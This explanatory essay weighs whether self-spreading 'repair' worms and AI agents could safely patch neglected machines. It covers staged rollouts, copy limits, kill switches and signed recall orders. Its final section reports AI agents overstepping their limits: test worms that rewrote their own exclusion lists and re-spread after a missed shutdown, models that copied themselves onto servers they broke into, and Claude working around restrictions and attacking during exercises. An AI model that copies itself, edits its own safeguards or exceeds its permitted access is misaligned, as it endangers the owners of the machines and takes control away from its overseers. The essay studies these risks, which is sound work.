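A mathematical proof could replace some of the human checking. A proof can cover every input up to a given size, while fuzzing tries many inputs but not all. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. This kind of work used to take experts years. The researchers turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into formal statements, and Claude wrote proofs that a computer could check line by line.

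Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 test entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. For each one, they establish that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and while writing them Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to a Russian report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). This is a real advance in checking whether a patch has removed a memory flaw, and it would have exposed some of the incomplete patches from DARPA's competition.

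A proof that a program never crashes would not have exposed the patch that rewrote links, because a program can exit normally after doing the wrong thing. If a patched library on the dentist's server dropped the last appointment of every day, a proof that the library never crashes would still hold. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that a checked proof establishes only what its specification states, about the model of the world that its writers chose. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, they argue, choosing the specification and the model becomes the hard part.

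The model is a simplified Linux computer with a RISC-V processor. According to OpenNET, it omits programs that do several things at once, misbehaving hardware, and dynamic linking, in which a program uses code from shared files on the machine where it runs. These files differ between computers, so the proofs leave out one of the main reasons a patch that worked in the laboratory fails elsewhere. Most PCs and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Leip believes is the first published proof covering an x86 Linux program from start to finish. Like Claude's proofs, it avoids dynamic linking, because the program carries its own copy of the library code it needs.

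According to Symbolic Software (2026), a harsh critic of the vendor, a formally verified cryptographic library produced wrong outputs because of a bug in an internal component it depended on. The vendor said the bug lay outside the verified code, which the critic calls accurate but misleading, since users got corrupted results either way. Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, a post for the vendor that month, that the vendor was revising its documentation to state its guarantees more precisely. A repairing worm's author would have to give a similar warning to people who never chose the software and will not read the documentation.

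### From source code to a running machine

DARPA's contestants worked on copies of programs, so a crash did no harm. They also had the source code, build tools, and usually a set of tests. If a worm reaches the computer that controls a hospital scanner, the imaging software may rely on a quirk that the worm's patch changes. A technician would check by scanning a test object and looking at the image, but the worm can't. If the repair needs a restart, the worm has to time it and may not be able to detect whether a patient is on the table. On a factory controller, a restart may stop a production line or leave a valve in the wrong position.

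The worm may also have no source code, because the makers of such equipment rarely publish it. This is less of an obstacle than it used to be. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, automatic systems patched compiled programs, though the organisers had written these for the contest and ran them on a special operating system. Claude's proofs also deal with compiled code. But a patch for compiled code fits one version of a program, and equipment that hasn't been updated for ten years may run a version that nobody else still has.

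There may be no one on hand to undo a bad repair. An open-source maintainer who accepts a bad patch can reverse it the same afternoon. But if an automatic repair stops a hospital scanner from starting at three in the morning, the hospital may have to wait for the manufacturer's engineer, who will first look for a hardware fault because nobody has told them the software changed.

These risks are one reason why operators leave such equipment alone. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI—and Global Security*, Goldstein quotes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks as saying that power plants and water systems often go years without updates because of "interoperability constraints and the possibility of cascading failures". Hendrycks rightly offers this as a reason why they are so exposed to AI-assisted attack. That exposure strengthens the case that they need repair, but it doesn't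 show that automatic repair would be safe, and the machines in greatest danger are often those on which a patch is most likely to break something.

An organisation that patches its own machines this way would know what they are for, but it would still face some of these difficulties. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron imagine "self-healing" networks in which AI agents write and install patches without waiting for the vendor. They think this would improve security but raise questions about correctness, compatibility and liability.

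### One failure in a thousand

Defenders of repairing worms can reply that scanners and factory controllers are a small minority. Most vulnerable machines are ordinary PCs, routers and cameras, and a repair may be as simple as turning off a service that nobody uses. But even a repair that works on 99.9% of machines, a very good result for software its author had never seen running on them, would break 10,000 machines if it spread to 10 million.

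Whether 10,000 failures are acceptable depends partly on what would have happened without the repair. If attackers would have taken over 500,000 of the machines, the failures might seem the lesser harm. But they are unlikely to be spread randomly across machines. A patch that clashes with one model of medical device will break every device of that model, and a patch with a basic mistake may break every machine it reaches.

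The usual protection is to release an update in stages. If a repair breaks one machine in 1,000, and the publisher sends it to 1% of 10 million machines, notices the problem and stops, the repair will have reached 100,000 machines and broken about 100.

The American security company CrowdStrike makes software that protects Windows computers and receives frequent small files describing new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out one of these files without releasing it in stages. The file referred to 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. A faulty checking program had let the file through. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all those running Windows. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

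CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers now crashed every time they started, before they could fetch the correction. Technicians had to go to them and delete the file by hand. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online. Its customers had chosen the software and knew whom to call. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, but at that time it sent smaller files like this one to everyone at once. If it had started with 1% of the same computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed.

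The case also shows why a remote undo command is not enough, since a bad repair can disable whatever would receive it. A safer design keeps the old software on the machine and returns to it automatically if the new version fails to start, as many phones do. But an old camera may have no room for a second copy, and returning to the old software also brings back the security hole.

### Whether a worm could spread in stages

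In principle, a worm could also stop after a certain number of machines and wait for results, but its normal growth leaves very little time to notice a problem. The table assumes a worm that spreads among 10 million machines as fast as Code Red did (β = 1.8 per hour) and breaks one in every thousand machines it repairs. It shows what happens if somebody notices the failures some time after the worm has reached 1% of the machines and can then stop every copy at once.

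| Delay after reaching 1% | Share of machines reached | Machines broken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 100 |
| 1 hour | 5.8% | 580 |
| 2 hours | 27% | 2,700 |
| 3 hours | 69% | 6,900 |
| 4 hours | 93% | 9,300 |

The worm would therefore have to pause by default and continue only after good results. Suppose it repairs 1,000 machines, waits a day, and then expands tenfold each time the results look good. It reaches all 10 million machines in five stages, with four days of waiting. That is faster than the weeks organisations usually take to patch a flaw, but far too slow to stop a worm like Code Red.

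The author would also learn less from the first stage than it seems. If the repair breaks one machine in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 machines breaks. It takes about 3,000 machines to bring that chance down to 5%. These figures assume a random sample, but a worm tends to find machines that are near one another or easy to reach. It could repair 100,000 home routers without trouble and not reach a hospital network until the final stage.

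To learn from earlier repairs, the worm would need to collect each machine's type, whether the hole had closed, and whether the machine had come back after a restart. A broken machine often can't report, so the worm would have to count silence as a possible failure, but people also switch machines off. If 2% of machines normally go silent during the waiting period, about 2,000 of 100,000 repaired machines would do so even if every repair worked, and chance alone would commonly move that number up or down by 44. An extra 100 failures would barely stand out, even if the worm's author knew the normal rate exactly. A comparison group of similar machines that the worm had left alone would help, but somebody would have to monitor those machines too.

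After a repair, the hardest thing to learn is whether the machine still does its job. A server can start normally and pass every automatic check, yet print the wrong appointment list. Vendors rely on customer complaints to catch what their tests miss, and CrowdStrike heard about its mistake quickly because customers complained. A worm could leave a message with an address for reporting trouble, as the man who altered MikroTik routers did, but this works only if somebody reads it. A worm that spreads slowly, in stages, suits old flaws on neglected machines, where a few days' delay matters little, but the owners of those machines are also the least likely to report a repair that has gone wrong.

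## Limiting, recalling and stopping a program that copies itself

A worm that repairs a thousand machines and then waits for results needs a way to make every copy wait. Its author can limit the number of copies each copy makes, the number of generations, the total number of copies, or how long they run. The author can also list the machines the worm may enter or must avoid, or keep a channel for sending it orders. Most of these limits are easy to write into a program with fixed instructions, but it is harder to be sure they will still hold after the program has copied itself a million times onto machines its author has never examined.

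### Keeping the reproduction number below 1

If each copy makes fewer than one new copy on average, the worm dies out without anyone having to stop it. One starting copy makes R copies on average, those make R² between them, and so on. Counting the starting copy, the average total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

With R at 0.9, each starting copy leads to a total of 10 copies, including itself. To cover a million machines, the operator would need to install about 100,000 starting copies by some other means. Someone who can do that can reach the other 900,000 machines in the same way, given about ten times as long. Each generation is smaller than the one before, so the worm no longer provides the exponential growth that was the reason for using it.

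Raising R towards 1 reduces the number of starting copies but leaves less room for error.

| R that the author aims for | Average total per starting copy | Starting copies needed for a million machines | Average total if the true R is 2% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 500,000 | 2.04 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100,000 | 12.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | No limit until the worm runs out of machines |

An error of 2% would be unusually small, because R depends on the network as well as the program. Suppose a worm makes enough attempts to have an R of 0.9 on a network where one machine in ten has the flaw. On a network where two in ten have it, the same worm has an R of 1.8 and grows exponentially. The worm's author can't know the proportion of machines with the flaw on every network it might reach.

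The number of descendants also varies widely by chance from one starting copy to another. If the number of new copies each copy makes varies randomly around 0.9 (usually modelled as a Poisson distribution), about 41% of starting copies make no copies at all, while a few have hundreds of descendants. These differences average out over 100,000 starting copies, but a wrong estimate of R would still make the predicted total wrong.

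### Counting generations, copies and hours

A cap on generations limits the number of copies without requiring an estimate of how many machines have the flaw. Each copy carries a generation number one higher than its parent's, and copies that reach the cap make no more. If each copy can make three new ones and the cap is five generations, the total is at most 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364.

The limits on the number of generations and on how many new copies each copy makes both have to hold. If a bug lets each copy make 30 new ones, five generations produce about 25 million. The generation cap is also a coarse control. If each copy makes three more, every extra generation roughly triples the total. Reaching a million machines then takes 13 generations, which could produce nearly 2.4 million copies. Wang and colleagues calculated that the average machine in an outbreak of Code Red's size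 is about twelve generations from the first, so a cap much higher than that would hardly restrict such a worm.

A budget directly limits the total number of copies. The starting copy has an allowance of, say, 1,000 copies and passes part of it to each copy it makes, so the total cannot exceed 1,000 however the worm spreads. This slows the worm only slightly, but the worm may stop early if a copy with a large allowance lands on a machine with no vulnerable neighbours. The limit also fails if somebody clones an infected virtual server or restores one from a backup, because the unspent allowance then exists twice. A budget also doesn't control which machines the worm enters, so all 1,000 copies could be in the same hospital.

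An expiry date limits how long a worm runs, but it is a poor way to control how many machines the worm infects. If a worm as fast as Code Red starts from one copy among 360,000 vulnerable machines, it reaches about 1,300 of them in four hours, 7,900 in five and 43,000 in six. Someone who wanted to stop it at 8,000 would have to predict its speed very accurately. A longer limit, such as Welchia's 120 days, removes the worm only after it has finished spreading.

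Expiry also needs a reliable clock, and a cheap camera may lose the date whenever the power fails. Counting hours since the program started can also fail. WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware worm, stopped scanning for new victims after 24 hours, but it could start again when the computer restarted, according to *WannaCry* (2017), an analysis by the security company Kryptos Logic.

Generation numbers, budgets and expiry dates are stored in each copy, so a damaged copy may lose them. If a fault occurs once in a million copies, a worm that copies itself a million times has a 63% chance of producing it at least once. A single copy that has lost its limit can spread unchecked if its descendants inherit the fault. A cryptographic check on each new copy would catch almost all accidental damage, but it would not catch a limit that the author had set wrongly.

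### A hundred dead machines at Xerox

Each segment of a Xerox worm carried the number of machines that the worm should occupy, which capped its size. If one segment went silent, the others found a replacement. One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running to exercise this mechanism, and the next morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. When anyone restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm soon took over the machine, loaded its program and crashed it again.

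Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the worm had become corrupted as it moved between machines, so that its start-up code no longer worked. Crashed copies did not count towards the worm's size, so the surviving copies kept looking for replacement machines and crashed those too. The worm probably never exceeded its cap on the number of copies running at once, but it had no limit on how many machines it could try.

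Some of the computers that might still have been running the worm were in locked rooms, but Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop because of an "ill-formed but very real concern" that something like this might happen. A separate control program sent a special message over the network, and every running copy stopped. The 100 crashed machines had no program running to receive the message, so somebody had to go to each one to revive it.

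They also found ways for a worm to outgrow its cap without corruption. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and somebody disconnects the equipment in the middle. Each segment stops receiving messages from the other and finds a replacement, so there are two complete worms when the connection returns. A fault that lets messages through in only one direction can have a similar effect.

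Shoch and Hupp made the worms more stable by having the segments exchange more information. A segment shut itself down if it repeatedly failed to receive information from the others. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop a worm that grew too large. They report that the worms ran flawlessly after the test period, one of them for more than a month, whereas Bontchev writes that runaway worms forced them to end the experiments.

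So people can control a self-copying program, at least when it runs on one kind of computer in one building and they can restart any machine by hand. The worm watcher was especially useful because it was separate from the worm, so a corrupted copy that exceeded its own limits could not switch it off.

### Who else can give the order

Nobody at Xerox had much reason to forge a stop message, but on a public network the program's author has to consider who else might send one.

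Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, tried to limit the copying of the worm he released in November 1988. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security without disrupting anyone's work. Several copies on one computer would slow it down and make the worm easier to notice, so the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy. But administrators could have kept the worm out by making their computers falsely answer yes. Morris therefore programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer.

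He badly underestimated how often copies would reach the same computer. If a computer answered yes 70 times, it ended up with ten extra copies. Many computers slowed to a halt or crashed.

*The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) describes further faults in the worm's check for other copies of itself. When two copies detected each other on a computer, one was supposed to quit, but it first spent some time trying to guess passwords. On a heavily loaded computer, the copies could fail to make contact, so the check worked worst where there were already too many copies. Spafford reports that one copy in seven never checked for others, which was probably the main cause of the overloading. He found no code in the worm for halting its spread.

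Morris had expected ordinary computer shutdowns, which happened every week or two, to clear the worm. When he saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and prevent reinfection. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Any recall order sent over a network can fail in this way if the worm has jammed that network.

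Morris had made the worm hard for other people to stop, and then couldn't stop it himself. Every author of a self-spreading program faces a similar dilemma. Someone else may learn to control a program that accepts commands after release, but the author can't recall one that accepts none, such as Welchia.

If the operators of a self-copying program abandon its command channel, someone else can take it over, as happened with PlugX. One version of this hostile program spread on USB drives and received commands from a single internet address, which its operators abandoned. Researchers at the security company Sekoia bought the address for $7, The Record reported, and received connections from more than 2.5 million different addresses in six months. The number of infected machines was probably different, since a machine's address can change and several machines can share one. Aimé and Meslay (2024)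 point out in *Unplugging PlugX* that anyone who controlled the command address could send the infected machines any command.

Sekoia's researchers did not want to misuse this power, and the FBI later used the same channel to delete PlugX from thousands of American machines. But if a beneficial worm's author lost interest or forgot to renew its domain name, someone else could take over the domain and would then control a botnet.

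PlugX also had a command to delete itself, but it might not remove the worm completely, according to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*. A more elaborate clean-up could also disinfect USB drives, but it would miss any that weren't plugged in at the time.

Signed orders would have kept the buyer of the PlugX address from commanding PlugX. The operator signs each order with a private key, and the copies ignore any order without a valid signature. Bontchev proposed this for updates and orders to terminate. He also wanted each site's administrator to be able to terminate the copies there. That order would be signed with the site's own key, because a forged one could harm a site that depended on the program.

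Signatures stop protecting the channel if someone steals the key, because the thief can then command every copy. If the operator loses the key, they can no longer recall any copies. The operator could split the key so that three of five people must approve an order, but getting three approvals takes time, and a worm as fast as Code Red grows about sixfold in an hour.

The operator could also restrict the channel so that it carries only a stop command. Someone who seized the channel could then end the protection but not use the machines for anything else. However, the operator couldn't send a correction if the repair turned out to be faulty, and stopping the worm would not undo damage it had already done. The restriction still seems worthwhile for a program that runs on strangers' machines.

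### WannaCry's accidental kill switch

The best-known kill switch, WannaCry's, was probably a mistake. On 12 May 2017, the program was encrypting files in British hospitals and many other places. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) describes how Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at Kryptos Logic who wrote as MalwareTech, ran a copy on a test machine and noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address to track the infection, as he often did with such addresses.

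When WannaCry started, it tried to contact an unregistered web address and quit if it got an answer. Hutchins thinks this check was meant to avoid analysis. Some test environments answer requests for any web address, even one that doesn't exist, so an answer would suggest that a researcher was watching. Once Hutchins had registered the address, every new copy that could reach it quit.

Hutchins briefly believed he had made things worse, because a colleague who read the code reported that registering the address had triggered the encryption. Another researcher said the opposite. Hutchins settled the matter by running the program twice, and it encrypted his test machine only when the address was blocked. An operator under pressure who had never tested a recall order could also misjudge whether it would stop the program or set it off.

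Kryptos Logic estimated that in about two weeks the switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections from doing their damage. The worm still broke into unpatched machines, but each new copy quit before encrypting any files. WannaCry checked the address only when it started, so a copy that was already running could keep attacking other machines until its computer restarted or its 24 hours ran out.

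WannaCry's kill switch was hard to keep online. The worm spread unless it got an answer from a particular web address, so the outbreak could resume if that address went offline. Attackers repeatedly flooded the address with traffic, some of it from the Mirai botnet. Kryptos Logic thought that some internet providers and firewall operators might have blocked it, presumably because it looked malicious, which would have exposed the machines they wanted to protect. French police seized two of the servers because they believed the servers were helping the worm, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Pixel Envy's *WannaCry, Two Years Later*.

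A beneficial worm could reverse this default, so that each copy works only while a central server keeps renewing its permission. If the server fails or somebody blocks it, the worm stops. This is a much safer way to fail, but attackers who want the machines to stay vulnerable can stop the repairs by knocking the server offline. Copies on networks with no outside connection could not work at all.

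Hutchins warned at the time that someone could remove the check and release the worm again, and people did. *WannaCry Aftershock*, Mackenzie's study for the security company Sophos, examined 5.1 million attempted infections from the last three months of 2018. Only 40 of them used the original file. The researchers obtained 2,725 altered versions, which made up nearly 98% of the attempts, and all of them bypassed the kill switch.

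The altered versions had become common because the switch restrained only the original. A limit inside a worm puts the copies it restrains at a disadvantage to any it doesn't. People made these changes deliberately, so a check for accidental damage would not have prevented them. Someone who captured a beneficial worm could remove its limits in the same way.

By luck, the altered versions were mostly harmless, because the part that encrypts files was broken in all 2,725. WannaCry skips computers that already have a copy, so the broken versions protected machines from the working version. Mackenzie calls this an unwanted vaccine, since the machines still had the flaw and other attackers could use it.

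### Weaver and Ellis's case against control

A list of permitted machines is meant to keep a worm from reaching places it should not. It is safer than a list of exclusions, because the worm leaves alone any machine that its author forgot to list. Both kinds of list work only if the worm can identify the machine it has found.

Weaver and Ellis criticise Nematodes, a proposal for controlled worms that follow a map of permitted networks, because such a map can fail to contain a worm. Many organisations use the same private internet addresses internally. If an employee's laptop picks up the worm at work and then joins a hospital's network, the worm may find addresses there that match its map. A wrong entry in an ordinary vulnerability scanner's list affects only the machines that match it, but a worm can carry the entry to new networks and act on it in each one.

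Targeting failed with NotPetya, which did severe harm well beyond Ukraine, as Halstead and Righetti note. Its attackers may have taken less care than a repairer would, so this is weak evidence about what careful targeting can achieve.

Nematodes also included safer options, in which the worm enters a machine only if it finds a token there or gets permission from a server. Weaver and Ellis reply that the owner could then, at much lower risk, install patch-management software, which receives updates from a central system. Their argument applies to any limit that needs the owner's cooperation, because an owner who will cooperate can use that software instead of a worm. Without that cooperation, the worm's author has to rely on limits built into the worm.

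Weaver and Ellis are equally doubtful about testing. A worm's effects are hard to predict even after a lot of testing, and a worm written in response to an attack gets almost none. Its author could prepare it in advance and have a detector release it automatically. But in 2006 the best detectors they knew of gave slightly more than one false alarm a day, so the worm would be released about once a day with no attack to stop. Having a person confirm each alarm would prevent this, but would give a real attack more time to spread.

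Weaver and Ellis conclude that the possible harm from a repairing worm has no practical upper limit and that the risk is never acceptable. Their argument is persuasive for machines that somebody manages. Central updates can also go badly wrong, as CrowdStrike's did, but the vendor can withdraw a faulty one. The dentist's server, however, has no patch-management software and nobody to install it, so the alternative to a worm may be no repair at all. The case against the worm then has to depend on the damage it could do there and elsewhere.

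FitzGerald (2005), in *Re*, a post to a security mailing list, accepted that somebody might be able to design a benign worm. But he wrote that with all the necessary safety checks, it would be "massively more complex and convoluted than any existing patch management system".

FitzGerald is probably right about worms that break in, though he didn't work out the argument in detail. Such a worm needs much of what a patch-management system has, including a way to identify machines, signed updates, failure reports and a way to undo bad changes. It also needs an exploit, a search method, limits on copying and a way to recall copies from machines its author can't otherwise reach. Each addition is more code that can fail. Leaving out the safeguards, as Welchia's author did, makes the worm simpler.

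### Inside one organisation's network

Defenders of beneficial worms have a better case when one organisation owns all the machines. In *RE*, a reply to FitzGerald, Stejerean (2005) thought an administrator might release a patching worm on their own network in an emergency. The worm should scan only the organisation's own addresses, remove itself on a set date, and be tested thoroughly in a laboratory first. Stejerean still thought there were usually much better ways to patch, and warned that an unstable exploit could crash important machines and get the administrator fired.

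On such a network, the administrator can back up the worm's internal limits with external ones. A firewall can stop the worm's traffic from leaving the network even if a damaged copy ignores its list of addresses. A program like the Xerox worm watcher can look for unexpected growth, and staff can disconnect part of the network or restart a machine by hand. None of this stops a laptop from carrying the worm out of the building, so the administrator would also have to keep portable machines out of the trial or check them before they left.

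In Bontchev's example, a company updates its virus scanner as each PC logs in, without using an exploit. If the new version has a bug, the company can send a fix the same way. Bontchev says several anti-virus companies already used this method successfully. This is good evidence that a company can control software that distributes itself, but most of the control comes from the central server and the company's authority over its own network.

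A patching worm might still help an organisation whose central system has lost track of some machines, mainly those behind internal firewalls that block ordinary scanners. But administrators often install those firewalls to protect fragile equipment, such as a factory's controllers, from the rest of the network.

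## AI agents that would spread and repair on their own judgement

A worm with fixed instructions cannot tell the dentist's forgotten server from a factory controller whose owner has left it unpatched on purpose, but an AI agent might be able to. It could find out what a machine does before changing anything, then choose a repair that suits the software there, or leave the machine alone and notify the owner. This is a strong new argument for beneficial worms, because an agent could make repairs safer on machines its author has never seen. But an agent that chooses its own actions is also harder to limit than a fixed program. No published experiment seems to have tested an agent that spreads in order to repair, so the evidence comes from hostile agents in laboratories and from ordinary agents that overstepped their instructions.

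### White blood cells

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people may need to release their own AI agents onto the internet as "kinds of white blood cells" against hostile ones. He made the suggestion in *Import AI 467*, an August 2026 issue of his newsletter on AI research, while discussing a worm built at the University of Toronto around an AI model. He expects the internet to become an ecology of attacking and defending agents.

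Clark makes the suggestion in one tentative sentence and does not say whether the defenders would copy themselves, enter machines without permission or repair anything. White blood cells mostly attack invaders, so his agents may be more like Reaper, which removed copies of Creeper, than Welchia, which also installed a patch.

Participants in an online discussion of self-copying agents looked more closely at the comparison with an immune system. They considered agents that consist of a few small text files and depend on a model that an AI company hosts. Such an agent can reproduce by copying its files to another server and starting a program there. One participant found this partly encouraging, because if anyone can start a self-copying agent, defenders can too.

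Another doubted the comparison because the body recognises its own immune cells, feeds them and lets them travel, while germs have to fight their way in. A defensive agent has no such privileges on the internet, where a hosting company or the dentist's server would treat it like any other unknown program. One answer was that people could create the privilege by giving defensive agents money and computing power and withholding both from hostile ones. That might work with companies that sell computing power or access to models, but it would not stop an agent like the Toronto worm, which its designers built to run on hijacked machines.

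A defensive agent also has to identify hostile agents. It usually can't read another agent's files, so it has to judge by behaviour. Hosting companies and model providers see far more of that behaviour than an agent moving through the network would. Even they would find it hard to identify a spreading agent, because ordinary businesses also open accounts, rent servers and copy files, and hostile agents may learn to imitate them.

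A defensive replica will probably lose to an otherwise equal hostile one, because it has to do something useful while the hostile one can put all its effort into surviving and copying itself. Copies may also change in harmful ways. The participant who raised this added that real immune systems have the same problem, since leukaemia and lymphoma are cancers of immune cells.

The same participant suggested giving defensive agents a way to identify themselves, so that model providers and security companies would not shut them down. A password would eventually leak, so a better option would be a permit with a trusted organisation's digital signature, a number unique to that agent and a date. The agent would shut down when the permit expired. Alternatively, an agent could prove that it was running on a security agency's servers.

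How long a permit should last depends on how often attackers steal them. Suppose 10,000 defensive agents are running, and attackers capture one in a thousand each day and can use its permit until it expires. If permits last 30 days, about 150 stolen ones will be valid at any time. If permits last one day, about five will be, but every agent must then reach the issuer daily to renew its permit.

A permit helps only if someone checks it. A model provider could check an agent's permit, but the dentist's server would not. The permit's inventor also had in mind mainly agents that stay where people put them, and wrote that letting them reproduce seemed at first glance to be a bad idea.

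In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the Toronto researchers Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) make the more modest suggestion of adapting their prototype to find and patch flaws, so that organisations can fix their own weaknesses before a hostile worm arrives. This would use the agent's ability to reason about unfamiliar machines without requiring it to copy itself or enter anyone else's network.

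### How far AI worms have spread in tests

Guan and colleagues released their worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows computers and simulated devices such as cameras. The worm reasoned using a freely downloadable model from 2025, small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and nobody guided it after launch. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, and the longest chains of copies reached seven generations. It also used published information to break into machines through flaws that became public after the model's training ended. A repairing agent would likewise need to act on new information to patch new flaws.

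The test network was easy to attack because every machine had at least one planted flaw and could reach every other machine, and none ran software that detects or blocks intruders. The researchers acknowledge this and say the results do not show whether the worm could find a few weak machines among many strong ones. In the main runs, the worm's model also ran on the laboratory's own processors. In a separate test, where the researchers gave the worm administrator access from the start, it set up a working model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

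The worm took about five days to reach half the network, or some 17 machines, and its numbers grew linearly at first. A technician who patches ten machines an hour would finish 17 in less than two hours. Guan and colleagues attribute the slowness to the hundreds of queries the worm has to send its model about each target, and they expect better hardware and models to speed it up. For now, an agent like this would lack the speed that is the usual reason for making a repair copy itself, but it would still be fast enough for a server that has been vulnerable for two years.

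The worm's failures are more worrying for repair. Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the worm had identified the right flaw and a suitable approach but wrote faulty code. Some attempts failed because the program under attack had stopped responding, probably after an earlier attempt by another replica. Such failures matter little for a hostile worm, which can try again or move on. But if a repairing agent crashes the appointment system on its first attempt, it causes the damage it was meant to prevent, even if another replica succeeds an hour later.

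The non-profit Palisade Research tested a related ability in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), asking models to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Both copied an open-weight model because they had no access to their own files. The best open-weight model copied itself in 33% of runs. In one demonstration it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in two hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction.

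Longer chains were much less reliable. Another open-weight model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, and in 9% and 6% at the two later steps, which had different flaws. With only one attempt at each step, it would complete all three about once in a thousand runs. A real worm could make many attempts, but it would also have to find its targets, whereas Air and colleagues had told the models where the targets were. Each target had a single easy flaw, no active defences, and login details that anyone who exploited the flaw could get.

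Size is another obstacle. The larger open-weight model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and a machine needs powerful graphics processors to run it. Air and colleagues think the difficulty of finding such machines is probably the main thing holding back self-copying models outside the laboratory. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security expert Watkins said that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and the experts interviewed expected so much data to look suspicious on a monitored network. This is a fair point about company networks, but a small office such as a dentist's usually has nobody monitoring its network.

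For a beneficial agent, this obstacle could be an advantage. The dentist's server cannot run a large model, so the agent would have to do its reasoning elsewhere. If it did so on its author's computers, the author could stop every replica's reasoning at once by switching those computers off. The author would also see every request and could require a person to approve any risky change. But if a central service already directs every repair, there is little need for agents that copy themselves.

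Smaller models may soon remove the obstacle. In October 2026 Anthropic published a study that used cheap Android television boxes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports the company's warning that freely available models may be months away from spreading on their own across gadgets such as smart TVs and ovens. The experiments gave different roles to different models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which runs only in data centres. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) points out that the experiments did not demonstrate a fully autonomous worm in the wild.

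If a television box can run a capable agent, a repairing agent could run on the neglected household devices that no vendor will ever patch. It would use the owner's electricity and processor, and its author could no longer stop it simply by switching off a central model. Hostile agents could spread to the same devices, probably sooner, since they would not have to avoid breaking them.

### Whether agents keep to their limits

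The Toronto team assumed that its worm would disable any safeguard it could reach. The worm's purpose was to gain full control of each machine, so the team could not rely on a firewall or kill switch there. The researchers therefore put their controls on the computers that hosted the virtual machines, outside the worm's reach. These controls blocked all traffic the team had not expressly allowed and served downloads from a local store, which made the internet appear to be available. A separate check kept anyone from accidentally starting the worm outside the laboratory, and another program continually tested whether the barriers were still in place.

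These precautions were needed because agents sometimes rewrote their own code, including a list of machines they were supposed to leave alone. The outer controls still worked, and nothing escaped.

These agents changed their exclusion list without being told to, because it was in the way. A fixed worm might also lose its list, but through a copying fault. An outer barrier made the agents' change harmless, and the open internet has no such barrier. An organisation could build one around its own network, but someone who writes an agent that enters strangers' machines has nowhere to put one.

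Stopping the agents was also harder than it looked. In one run, the researchers had accidentally included the test network's administrator passwords with the worm, and it spread very quickly. After 80 hours they shut down every agent process except one, which they had missed. That agent still had the passwords and spread across the network again. The team excluded this run from its main results, and the passwords made it an extreme case. Still, the researchers overlooked one agent even with full access to all 33 machines, and anyone recalling a million agents would need to miss a far smaller share of them.

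These agents had a hostile goal, so they are an imperfect guide to how a well-meaning agent would behave. Ordinary agents have overstepped their limits too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around restrictions on data and browsing. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

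A month earlier, Anthropic had assessed more serious incidents, in which Claude took offensive actions while trying to solve cybersecurity exercises. When researchers edited the record of one incident to add stronger signs that the situation was real, Mythos 5 recognised a higher chance of doing real harm but still attacked. However, Claude never strayed from the exercises, never hid what it had done, and sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That assessment does not apply to a repair agent that breaks into machines, because its instructions would include breaking in.

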